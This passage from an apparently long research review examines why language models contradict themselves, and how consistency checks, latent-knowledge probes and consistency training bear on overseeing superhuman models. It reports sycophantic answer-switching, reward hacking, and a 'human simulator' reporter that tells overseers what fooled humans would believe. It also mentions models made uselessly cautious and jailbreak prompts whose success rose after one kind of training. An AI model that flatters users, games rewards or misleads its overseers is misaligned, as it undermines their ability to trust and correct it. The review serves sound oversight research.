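Ability may also affect whether a model gives way to a user. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured seven models' uncertainty before challenging them. They sampled answers to each multiple-choice question up to 100 times and calculated the entropy. They then let the model choose among four options, suggested a fifth that was always wrong, and asked for a final decision. On average, the models switched to the new option at these rates:

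| Subject | When certain (entropy of zero) | When uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

The effect varied a lot between models. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when certain and 77% when uncertain. On business questions, Olmo 3.1 32B switched about 5% of the time in both cases.

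Uncertainty explains only a small part of the switching. Leaving out every uncertain question lowered average switching rates by only two to three percentage points. Guo and colleagues attribute switching under certainty to post-training and the extra switching under uncertainty to gaps in knowledge. Both explanations are open to question. A model that gives the same answer 100 times may hold it more or less firmly. Entropy does not capture this difference, but Yao and colleagues measured it directly. Varied answers could also come from imitating people who disagree, although ignorance is more likely on specialist exam questions.

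The researchers also varied who made the suggestion. Attributing it to an expert, such as a panel of senior economists, generally made the models switch more often. On economics questions, this affected Mistral and Qwen 2.5 mainly when they were certain, but GPT-5.4 mainly when it was uncertain. This design nearly crosses a cue with a measure of ability, but the cue describes the person objecting, not the person answering. All the models were post-trained, and Guo and colleagues recommend comparing them with base models.

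### Secrets that change during a game

Giving a model one role in a game also holds the speaker fixed. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had a model secretly choose one of ten numbers, or one of ten named things, and answer another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, they asked the model what it had chosen in a separate copy of the conversation, so the question couldn't influence the game.

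Every model changed its choice at least once in 94% or more of the games for which the researchers report a figure. GPT-4o did so on 43% of turns when choosing numbers and 23% when choosing named things. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 100% and 12%. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature of the model hiding the secret to zero, so random sampling can't explain most of the changes. Reasoning didn't reliably help. It raised DeepSeek-v3.1's rate from 38% to 54% with numbers but lowered it from 38% to 27% with named things.

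The role never changed, and the models kept their choice when the conversation stated it. As in the Hangman experiments by Baldelli and colleagues, the most likely cause of the changing choices is that the model had nowhere to store the secret. GPT-4o's answers did not visibly contradict each other even while its choice kept changing, so a speaker can be consistent in the text when the model has no fixed choice.

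Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B in several ways. Training it to keep its probabilities close to those at the start of the game reduced changes from 37% to 14% of turns, but the model still visibly contradicted itself in every game. Training it only on the choices it had reported reduced changes only slightly, to 32% of turns, but cut visible contradictions to 14% of games. Fixing one kind of inconsistency therefore doesn't necessarily fix the other.

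### Scale and the share of errors that are random

If contradictions come from missing ability, they should eventually become rarer as models grow. Researchers disagree about whether this happens, partly because they measure different things.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They usually sampled each model at least 30 times per question and divided its error into two parts:

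error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from the typical one. The main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by error. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model that is usually right but occasionally wrong.

As Qwen3 models grew larger, their scores fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, a trend the researchers describe as noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the minimum of a function. Bias fell faster than variance as these networks grew. In every model they tested, longer reasoning was associated with higher scores.

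In an appendix, Graham and colleagues object that this ratio can rise while a model becomes more consistent. Let g be the share of answers that are correct and m the share that match the model's most common answer. When each sample is a single letter, the score for a question is approximately

(1 − m) / (1 − g).

If the most common answer is correct, m equals g and the score is 1, no matter how rare the mistakes are. Using the original code, Graham and colleagues found that a model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1.000, one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125, and one that splits its answers evenly among three options scores 0.940.

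The problem remains when the measure combines many questions. Suppose a small model answers two questions ten times each. It gets one right six times and gives the same wrong answer to the other every time. Four of its answers differ from its usual answer to the question and 14 are wrong, so it scores 4/14, or 0.29. A larger model gets one question right nine times and the other eight times. Three of its answers differ from its usual ones, and those three are its only errors, so it scores 3/3, or 1.

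Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the original data with four other measures, including entropy and how often two answers to the same question disagree. In the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, both on the hardest fifth of a general-knowledge test and on a set of difficult science questions.

Larger models contradict themselves less often, but a greater share of their remaining errors is erratic. These findings are compatible because, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, that share can rise while the number of errors falls. The share may help predict what kind of failure to expect, but the rate of contradiction matters more for deciding whether greater ability removes contradictions, and it supports the capability-deficit account.

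The result about long reasoning is harder to dismiss because a difference in accuracy can't explain it. Hägele and colleagues compared a model's longer and shorter runs on each question and found similar accuracy, but much more erratic errors in the longer runs. Long reasoning may not be the cause, however, because a model may reason for longer when it is already struggling.

### Scale and preferences

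A similar dispute concerns preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

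They also fitted each model with a utility function, which gives every outcome a score μ and an uncertainty σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. The function fitted larger models better. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports the same trend in 20 models that had to perform the tasks they chose: more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.

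Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that a model's consistent ranking of a fixed list may not extend to new options. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They created 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the ladder's outcome as that outcome improved.

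Pass rates ranged from 10% to 80%, with no clear rise with size. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but the middle one did best either way:

| GPT-5.4 version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25% | 58% |
| Mini | 54% | 74% |
| Standard | 41% | 59% |

When the post-trained models chose directly between two versions from the same ladder, they preferred the better one 91–99% of the time. So they could recognize the right order, but they didn't apply it reliably when comparing each version with something else.

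However, a model that always chooses the ladder's outcome passes the test even if its choices don't respond to the improvements, while one tiny dip is enough to fail. This affects the study's most striking comparison, in which the base version of GLM-4.5 passed 10% of the time and the post-trained version passed 80% without reasoning. The researchers scored the base model from its probabilities, where tiny dips are easy to detect, but scored the other models by counting their choices, which were mostly all-or-nothing. On a measure of how closely the results follow a rising curve, the two versions were almost equal, at 0.964 and 0.957. The large gap in pass rates is therefore poor evidence that post-training made the model more coherent.

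Models did worst on ladders about religion and personal freedom and best on those about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this may be "model fidelity", a faithful reproduction of disagreements in the training text. That would support the mixture-of-speakers account, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

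Disagreement between speakers isn't enough to produce these reversals, either. Suppose one kind of speaker chooses an outcome 60% of the time and another chooses it 20% of the time, and improving the outcome raises both figures by ten points. If the mixture of speakers stays the same, the overall rate also rises by ten points. It can fall only if the new wording changes who is likely to be speaking. If the first kind's share drops from 70% to 30%, the overall rate falls from 48% to 42%, even though both kinds now choose the outcome more often. Ajayi and colleagues didn't test whether their wording changed the mixture.

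Mazeika and colleagues are probably right that larger models rank a fixed list more consistently, and Ajayi and colleagues are probably right that a consistent ranking doesn't guarantee sensible choices when the options change. Neither result shows what happens when the speaker changes.

### An experiment that crosses speaker and ability

Each of these studies varies part of what a direct test would need:

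| Study | Speaker | Difficulty or uncertainty | Model size or capability | Training stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | No | No | Yes | No |
| Yamin and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Only their own fine-tuning |
| Guo and colleagues | Only the person objecting | Yes | No | No |
| Hägele and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ajayi and colleagues | No | No | Yes | One base model |

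The missing experiment would vary all four at once. It would need questions of four kinds, because people often disagree more about difficult subjects:

| | Speakers agree | Speakers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | What is the capital of France? | Does shaving make hair grow back thicker? |
| Hard | Where did Oasis play its first gig? | Does an obscure herbal remedy work? |

Experimenters could measure difficulty by how often a reference model answers correctly in a plain exam format, and disagreement by surveying people. The speakers must be people who would plausibly know the answers to the questions they agree on. For example, both speakers in the Oasis question could be devoted fans, so a wrong answer can't come from imitating someone who has never heard of the band.

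Each question would appear in four versions: with no cue, with a cue for a speaker who trusts medical research, with a cue for one who trusts folk remedies, and with a sentence of similar length that contains no information about beliefs. The cues should describe the person answering, not the person asking. They also shouldn't mention the subject of the question, because the model could treat the cues as evidence about that subject. Separate questions about other folk beliefs would show whether a cue had worked.

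The models should come from one family with at least three sizes and public checkpoints from every stage of training. The earliest checkpoint should predate any instruction data, so it can't be the finished base version of a model like Olmo 3. All the checkpoints should receive the same plain transcript, and the post-trained ones should also answer in their normal chat format.

With 50 questions of each kind, four cues, 12 checkpoints and 20 samples, the transcript part would require 192,000 answers, fewer than the roughly 420,000 calls that Ajayi and colleagues report for their ladders.

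The experimenters could then split the entropy of the answers as Graham and colleagues did, with the speaker as the framing. The table gives made-up results for base models on the shaving question, with the two speaker cues used equally often:

| Account and model | True answers, research cue | True answers, folk cue | Entropy within speakers | Entropy between speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of speakers, small model | 85% | 60% | 0.55 | 0.04 |
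| Mixture of speakers, large model | 95% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Capability deficit, small model | 70% | 70% | 0.61 | 0 |
| Capability deficit, large model | 97% | 97% | 0.13 | 0 |

The mixture-of-speakers account would gain support if the cues changed answers mainly on questions where speakers disagree, whether easy or hard, and if strong cues still did so after post-training.

Results would favour missing ability as the explanation if contradictions occurred mostly on hard questions, including those on which the speakers agree, and if the speaker cues had no more effect than the uninformative sentence at any model size or stage of training.

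A mixed result is quite likely, since both accounts can be true of one model. The entropy split would then help show how much each process contributes for each kind of question. The research cue might also make facts easier to retrieve. If it improved answers about Oasis, where both speakers should know the answer, experimenters could estimate this effect and allow for it.

Experimenters could also run every prompt with and without reasoning. Reasoning should reduce mistakes from failed retrieval or calculation, but a model imitating someone who trusts folk remedies might reason its way to the myth.

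With a smaller budget, the most useful experiment would be to compare how a small and a large base model answer easy but disputed questions with the folk cue. The mixture-of-speakers account predicts that the larger model will give more false answers, while the capability-deficit account predicts fewer.

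## Which speaker consistency checks should measure

People can't grade the answers of a model that knows more than they do, but they may still notice when two of its answers can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed overseeing such models by looking for these contradictions in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. People can check this without knowing Argentina's real chances.

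Each check relies on a rule that the true answers must obey. When a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, although the check doesn't show which. Answers that obey the rule may all be wrong.

Fluri and colleagues first tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine much stronger than any human player. It scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or reflecting a board makes no difference to the game if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. In 200,000 such positions, the engine's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions made inconsistencies 3 to 6.6 times less common. A program that looked for inconsistencies found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

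Leela learned chess by playing against itself, so it has no human authors to imitate, and its contradictions are errors. The contradictions of the language models in the same study are harder to interpret. GPT-4 forecast sports records that got worse in later years, and GPT-3.5 was sometimes more willing to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record. Both models are old, but the same difficulty applies to any model that imitates people.

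### One check answered by two speakers

Suppose an overseer wants to check whether a model believes that lightning can strike the same place twice, which is true. The overseer first words the claim chattily, which evokes folk authors, who affirm it 35% of the time. The overseer then words the negation like a physics textbook, which evokes experts, who affirm the negation 8% of the time. The two figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 43%.

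Each kind of speaker may still be perfectly coherent:

| Who answers | Affirm the claim | Affirm the negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk authors, then experts | 35% | 8% | 43% |
| Experts, then folk authors | 92% | 65% | 157% |
| Folk authors both times | 35% | 65% | 100% |
| Experts both times | 92% | 8% | 100% |
| An even mix both times | 63.5% | 36.5% | 100% |

The failed check reveals a bad answer, since 35% is too low a probability for a true claim. But the overseer might conclude that the model is confused about lightning, when the wording has only changed which speaker it imitates. The folk authors pass the check even though they lean towards the false claim.

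The size of the failure is

sum − 1 = (w₁ − w₂) × (a − b),

where w₁ and w₂ are the experts' shares of the answers under the two wordings, and a and b are the rates at which experts and folk authors affirm the claim. Here it is (0 − 1) × (0.92 − 0.35), or −0.57. Much smaller shifts also matter. If the second wording raised the experts' share by only 20 percentage points, the sum would still be 11 points too low. The failure disappears if the two kinds of speaker agree, or if both wordings evoke the same mixture.

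An overseer can repeat a failed consistency check with a prompt that specifies the same speaker for both questions. If the failure disappears, a change of speaker is a likely cause. If it remains, the model is probably failing to connect the two questions. But the overseer has to decide which speaker to specify.

### Four possible targets

| Target | How to evoke it | What a failed check detects | What happens when no human author knows the answer |
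|---|---|---|---|
| The default Assistant | Ask in an ordinary chat | Contradictions that users will meet | It may give answers that human raters would find convincing |
| The most expert speaker | Describe a careful specialist in the prompt | Lapses in the model's portrayal of that specialist | A faithful portrayal includes the specialist's ignorance |
| An aggregate of speakers | Average the answers over a fixed set of speaker prompts | Mostly incoherence within the speakers | Mistakes that the speakers share survive the averaging |
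| What the model itself represents as true | Read it from the activations, or train the model to report it | Contradictions in the model's own picture of the world | The model may have worked out the answer, but people can't confirm that they are reading it |

The Assistant is the natural speaker to check when people will act on its answers. The check should use the format of a real chat, because an inconsistency that appears only in an exam-style prompt may never affect a user. Passing is weak evidence of knowledge, though, because an Assistant that always says a question is too uncertain to answer never contradicts itself.

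A specialist, such as the "Professor Smith" of the TruthfulQA experiment, is a better target for questions that some people can answer but most get wrong. But on an open scientific problem, a faithful imitation of today's best specialist would say that nobody knows the answer, or would repeat the guess most specialists favour, even if the model could work out the answer. Asking for a scientist far more capable than any human doesn't obviously help. No such scientist wrote any of the training text, so the model would have to invent one, perhaps from science fiction, and a consistency check would then measure how well it had constructed the character.

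Averaging is attractive because a fixed mixture of coherent speakers always passes the negation check, as the last row of the lightning table shows. But the mixture can fail more complicated checks. Suppose one speaker gives B a probability of 90%, and A a probability of 90% if B is true, so the probability that both are true is 81%. Another speaker gives 10%, 10% and 1% for the same three probabilities. Both speakers are coherent, but their averages are 50%, 50% and 41%, and the third figure should be the product of the first two, which is 25%. An overseer who checks averages therefore has to choose rules that averaging preserves. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that nearly every author makes, as the experiments on transcendence showed.

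For everyday oversight, consistency checks should probably measure the Assistant, with separate tests of whether cues make the model imitate other speakers again. For questions that no human author could answer, only the model's own representation of the truth could contain an answer that none of the imitated speakers would give, but extracting it is difficult.

### The human simulator

The obvious approach is to train the model to report what it represents. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering.

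The developers add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple situations in which people are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly:

- A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe, and gives that answer.

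Their answers differ only when people would be fooled. If the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. Training can't distinguish between them, because people can't supply correct answers for such cases. If people mislabel even some of the simple cases, the human simulator fits the training data better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

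The human simulator is, in effect, one more speaker. It would also pass a consistency check, because a fooled observer's beliefs about the vault are consistent: the diamond is there, nobody has stolen it and the camera works.

Entrants in a prize competition on this problem looked for ways to penalize the human simulator. One idea, described in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could satisfy this by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick a possible world that fits the video, then describing that world. Its answers would vary between situations, but each set of answers would describe one coherent world.

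### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels are the problem, one alternative is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, developed a method called contrast-consistent search. They write each yes-or-no question twice, once ending in "Yes" and once in "No", and record the model's activations for both. After removing the average difference that the last word makes, they fit a probe that gives each version a probability of being true. Ordinary truth probes learn from labelled statements, but this one learns only by minimizing

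(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" versions. The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalizes a probe that avoids contradiction by giving everything 50%. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a penalty of 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 have a penalty of 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. When UnifiedQA's prompt began with a series of wrong answers, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. The probe seemed to be detecting something other than what the current speaker would say. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the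 other models, so this evidence is weak.

The method also doesn't identify which side is true. A probe that gets every answer backwards can have the same penalty as one that gets every answer right, so Burns and colleagues used the correct labels to decide which way to read the result. They suggest that logical relations between statements could settle this without labels.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, raised a more basic objection. A probe can have a penalty of zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they have an even number of words. It only has to set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The consistency rule therefore doesn't single out knowledge. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so the researchers tested this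 with several models, including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

In one experiment, each film review ended with the word "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many had learned to separate the two words perfectly. In another, each prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and said that she thought the review was positive or negative, also chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.

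Farquhar and colleagues concede that these probes might not represent Alice's belief, and might just detect whether the word for Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. Their next experiment is harder to explain this way, because Alice gave no opinion on the text the probes had to classify. The probes had to detect the text's topic, and the prompt contained examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given about companies, but remained accurate on other topics. Those probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

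The consistency rule may not have contributed much to the original success. A standard statistical method made similar predictions without the rule, by finding the largest source of variation in the activations.

Burns was more hopeful in a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, which suggests that such methods might recover superhuman beliefs from a model. Farquhar and colleagues credit Burns with a possible defence of this idea, that a model may have only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the one for the model's own beliefs. They doubt that the list would be short, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. The beliefs of any coherent person obey the same rules as knowledge,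 so adding more rules wouldn't exclude them. This objection follows from the mixture-of-speakers account, and the problem should get worse as models improve, because better models can represent more people accurately.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a richer notion of coherence. Their method, internal coherence maximization, takes a set of unlabelled claims and looks for the true-or-false labels that best fit together according to a base model. The score of a set of labels is

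α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of logical contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The logical rules are simple, such as that two different answers to one sum can't both be right. They stop the method from giving every claim the same label, which would be easy to predict. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

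With Llama 3 models, this worked about as well as training on the correct labels, both for TruthfulQA and for judging solutions to maths problems. It worked better than training on crowd workers' labels for judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. The results were so good that Wen and colleagues checked several times that the correct labels hadn't leaked into the process. On a task at which models outperform people, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, the method was 80% accurate, while human judges were an estimated 60% accurate.

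The method can't find a concept if nothing prompts the model to use it. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, it did no better than chance at judging which poems were "better".

If models imitate a mixture of speakers, the method's success on TruthfulQA is surprising, because a folk author's labels would also predict one another and needn't break the logical rules. Suppose a model can infer each of 100 expert labels from the other 99 with 90% probability, and each of 100 folk labels with 95% probability. The sums of log-probabilities are −10.5 and −5.1, so the method would choose the folk labels. For Llama 3, the true labels evidently predicted one another better. Perhaps the model had learned a general idea of a truthful author, as Joshi and colleagues propose, while people who believe one myth don't reliably believe the others.

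This may not hold for harder subjects. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that maximizing coherence improves accuracy when the pretrained model's expectations approximate the process that generates the data well. That condition may well fail for a question that all human authors get wrong. Krestnikov similarly expects that ordinary training would not filter out a coherent system of false beliefs.

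Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods under less favourable conditions. They tested contrast-consistent search itself, but replaced internal coherence maximization with a procedure that needs less compute, in which a model labels examples and then uses its own labels as a guide for the next round. Their results therefore apply only indirectly to internal coherence maximization.

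Opinions were again a strong distraction. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than two. In a test of whether politicians' statements were factually correct, the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgments, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics.

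Canavan and colleagues could see these failures only because they had the correct labels. Someone using such a method to detect crimes that people would miss might not learn that it had found the wrong concept until something went badly wrong.

### Whether consistency training makes models truthful

Developers can also train a model to pass consistency checks. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose this as a general goal for language models. Ordinary training grades one answer at a time, so it can miss faults that appear only across several answers, such as sycophancy and failures to apply a new fact to related questions. Their objective penalizes the model whenever a group of answers breaks a rule like those of Fluri and colleagues.

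Such a penalty can make answers match without making them true. In the lightning example, a model affirms the true claim 92% of the time as an expert and 35% as a folk author. Training could remove the disagreement by raising the folk figure to 92% or by lowering the expert figure to 35%. The same ambiguity arises when a model's behavior conflicts with its description of itself. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), a model complies with a request that its stated rule forbids. Training can fix the inconsistency by teaching the model to refuse the request or to state a looser rule.

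Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training on good answers, because a model might otherwise avoid contradictions by becoming uselessly cautious. They don't want models to be perfectly consistent, and they leave open when consistency becomes harmful rigidity. For example, a model trained to avoid sycophancy by ignoring every claim a user makes would be more consistent but less reasonable, because those claims can be good evidence.

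Experiments confirm that the starting point matters. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), two researchers at the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned open models to have particular faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. With all methods combined, the training reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%, but sycophancy in only 25%.

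Two of the methods train a model to respond to a prompt that contains a misleading cue as it would without the cue. They reduced reward hacking by an average of 55 and 49 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 19 and 10, although the smaller increase could be due to chance. Irpan and colleagues had earlier found that such training reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the conflict to differences between the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, whose answers without the cue were usually fine. The models in the new experiments were often sycophantic even without the cue, so they learned to be sycophantic with it too.

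They suspect that consistency training strengthens whatever a model does consistently. Their sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while their reward-hacking models tried a different trick each time. But some of the benefit may not come from consistency, because training the models on their own most probable answers also reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment in most runs. It left sycophancy almost unchanged.

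In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), Gautam, Shah and colleagues used the same approach to stop other speakers from returning. Facts from Hitler's biography in a prompt can lead a model to answer as Hitler. The researchers trained Gemma 3 27B to answer 200 such prompts as it would have without the facts. Afterwards, it no longer adopted any of 44 personas, 43 of which had not appeared in training. Similar training also nearly eliminated the bad behavior that returns in inoculated models when they are given the training prompt or a paraphrase of it.

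This training improves control over who is speaking. A consistency check on the trained model would be easier to interpret, because fewer prompts would change the speaker. But the training target is the model's own usual answer, so it can't correct what the Assistant gets wrong everywhere. The training can also spread a response to situations where that response is harmful. When Gautam and colleagues trained the model to stay calm and keep helping after repeated rejection, prompts designed to get around its refusals succeeded 87% of the time, up from 49%.

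Researchers need to know which answers are correct to tell whether training has made a model more truthful or only more consistent. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* can separate gains in consistency from gains in accuracy only because it uses questions with known answers. An overseer of a superhuman model could run the same test on questions that people have already settled, but would have to assume that the result holds for other questions. The human simulator is a counterexample, because it answers every settled question correctly and can still be wrong on the others.
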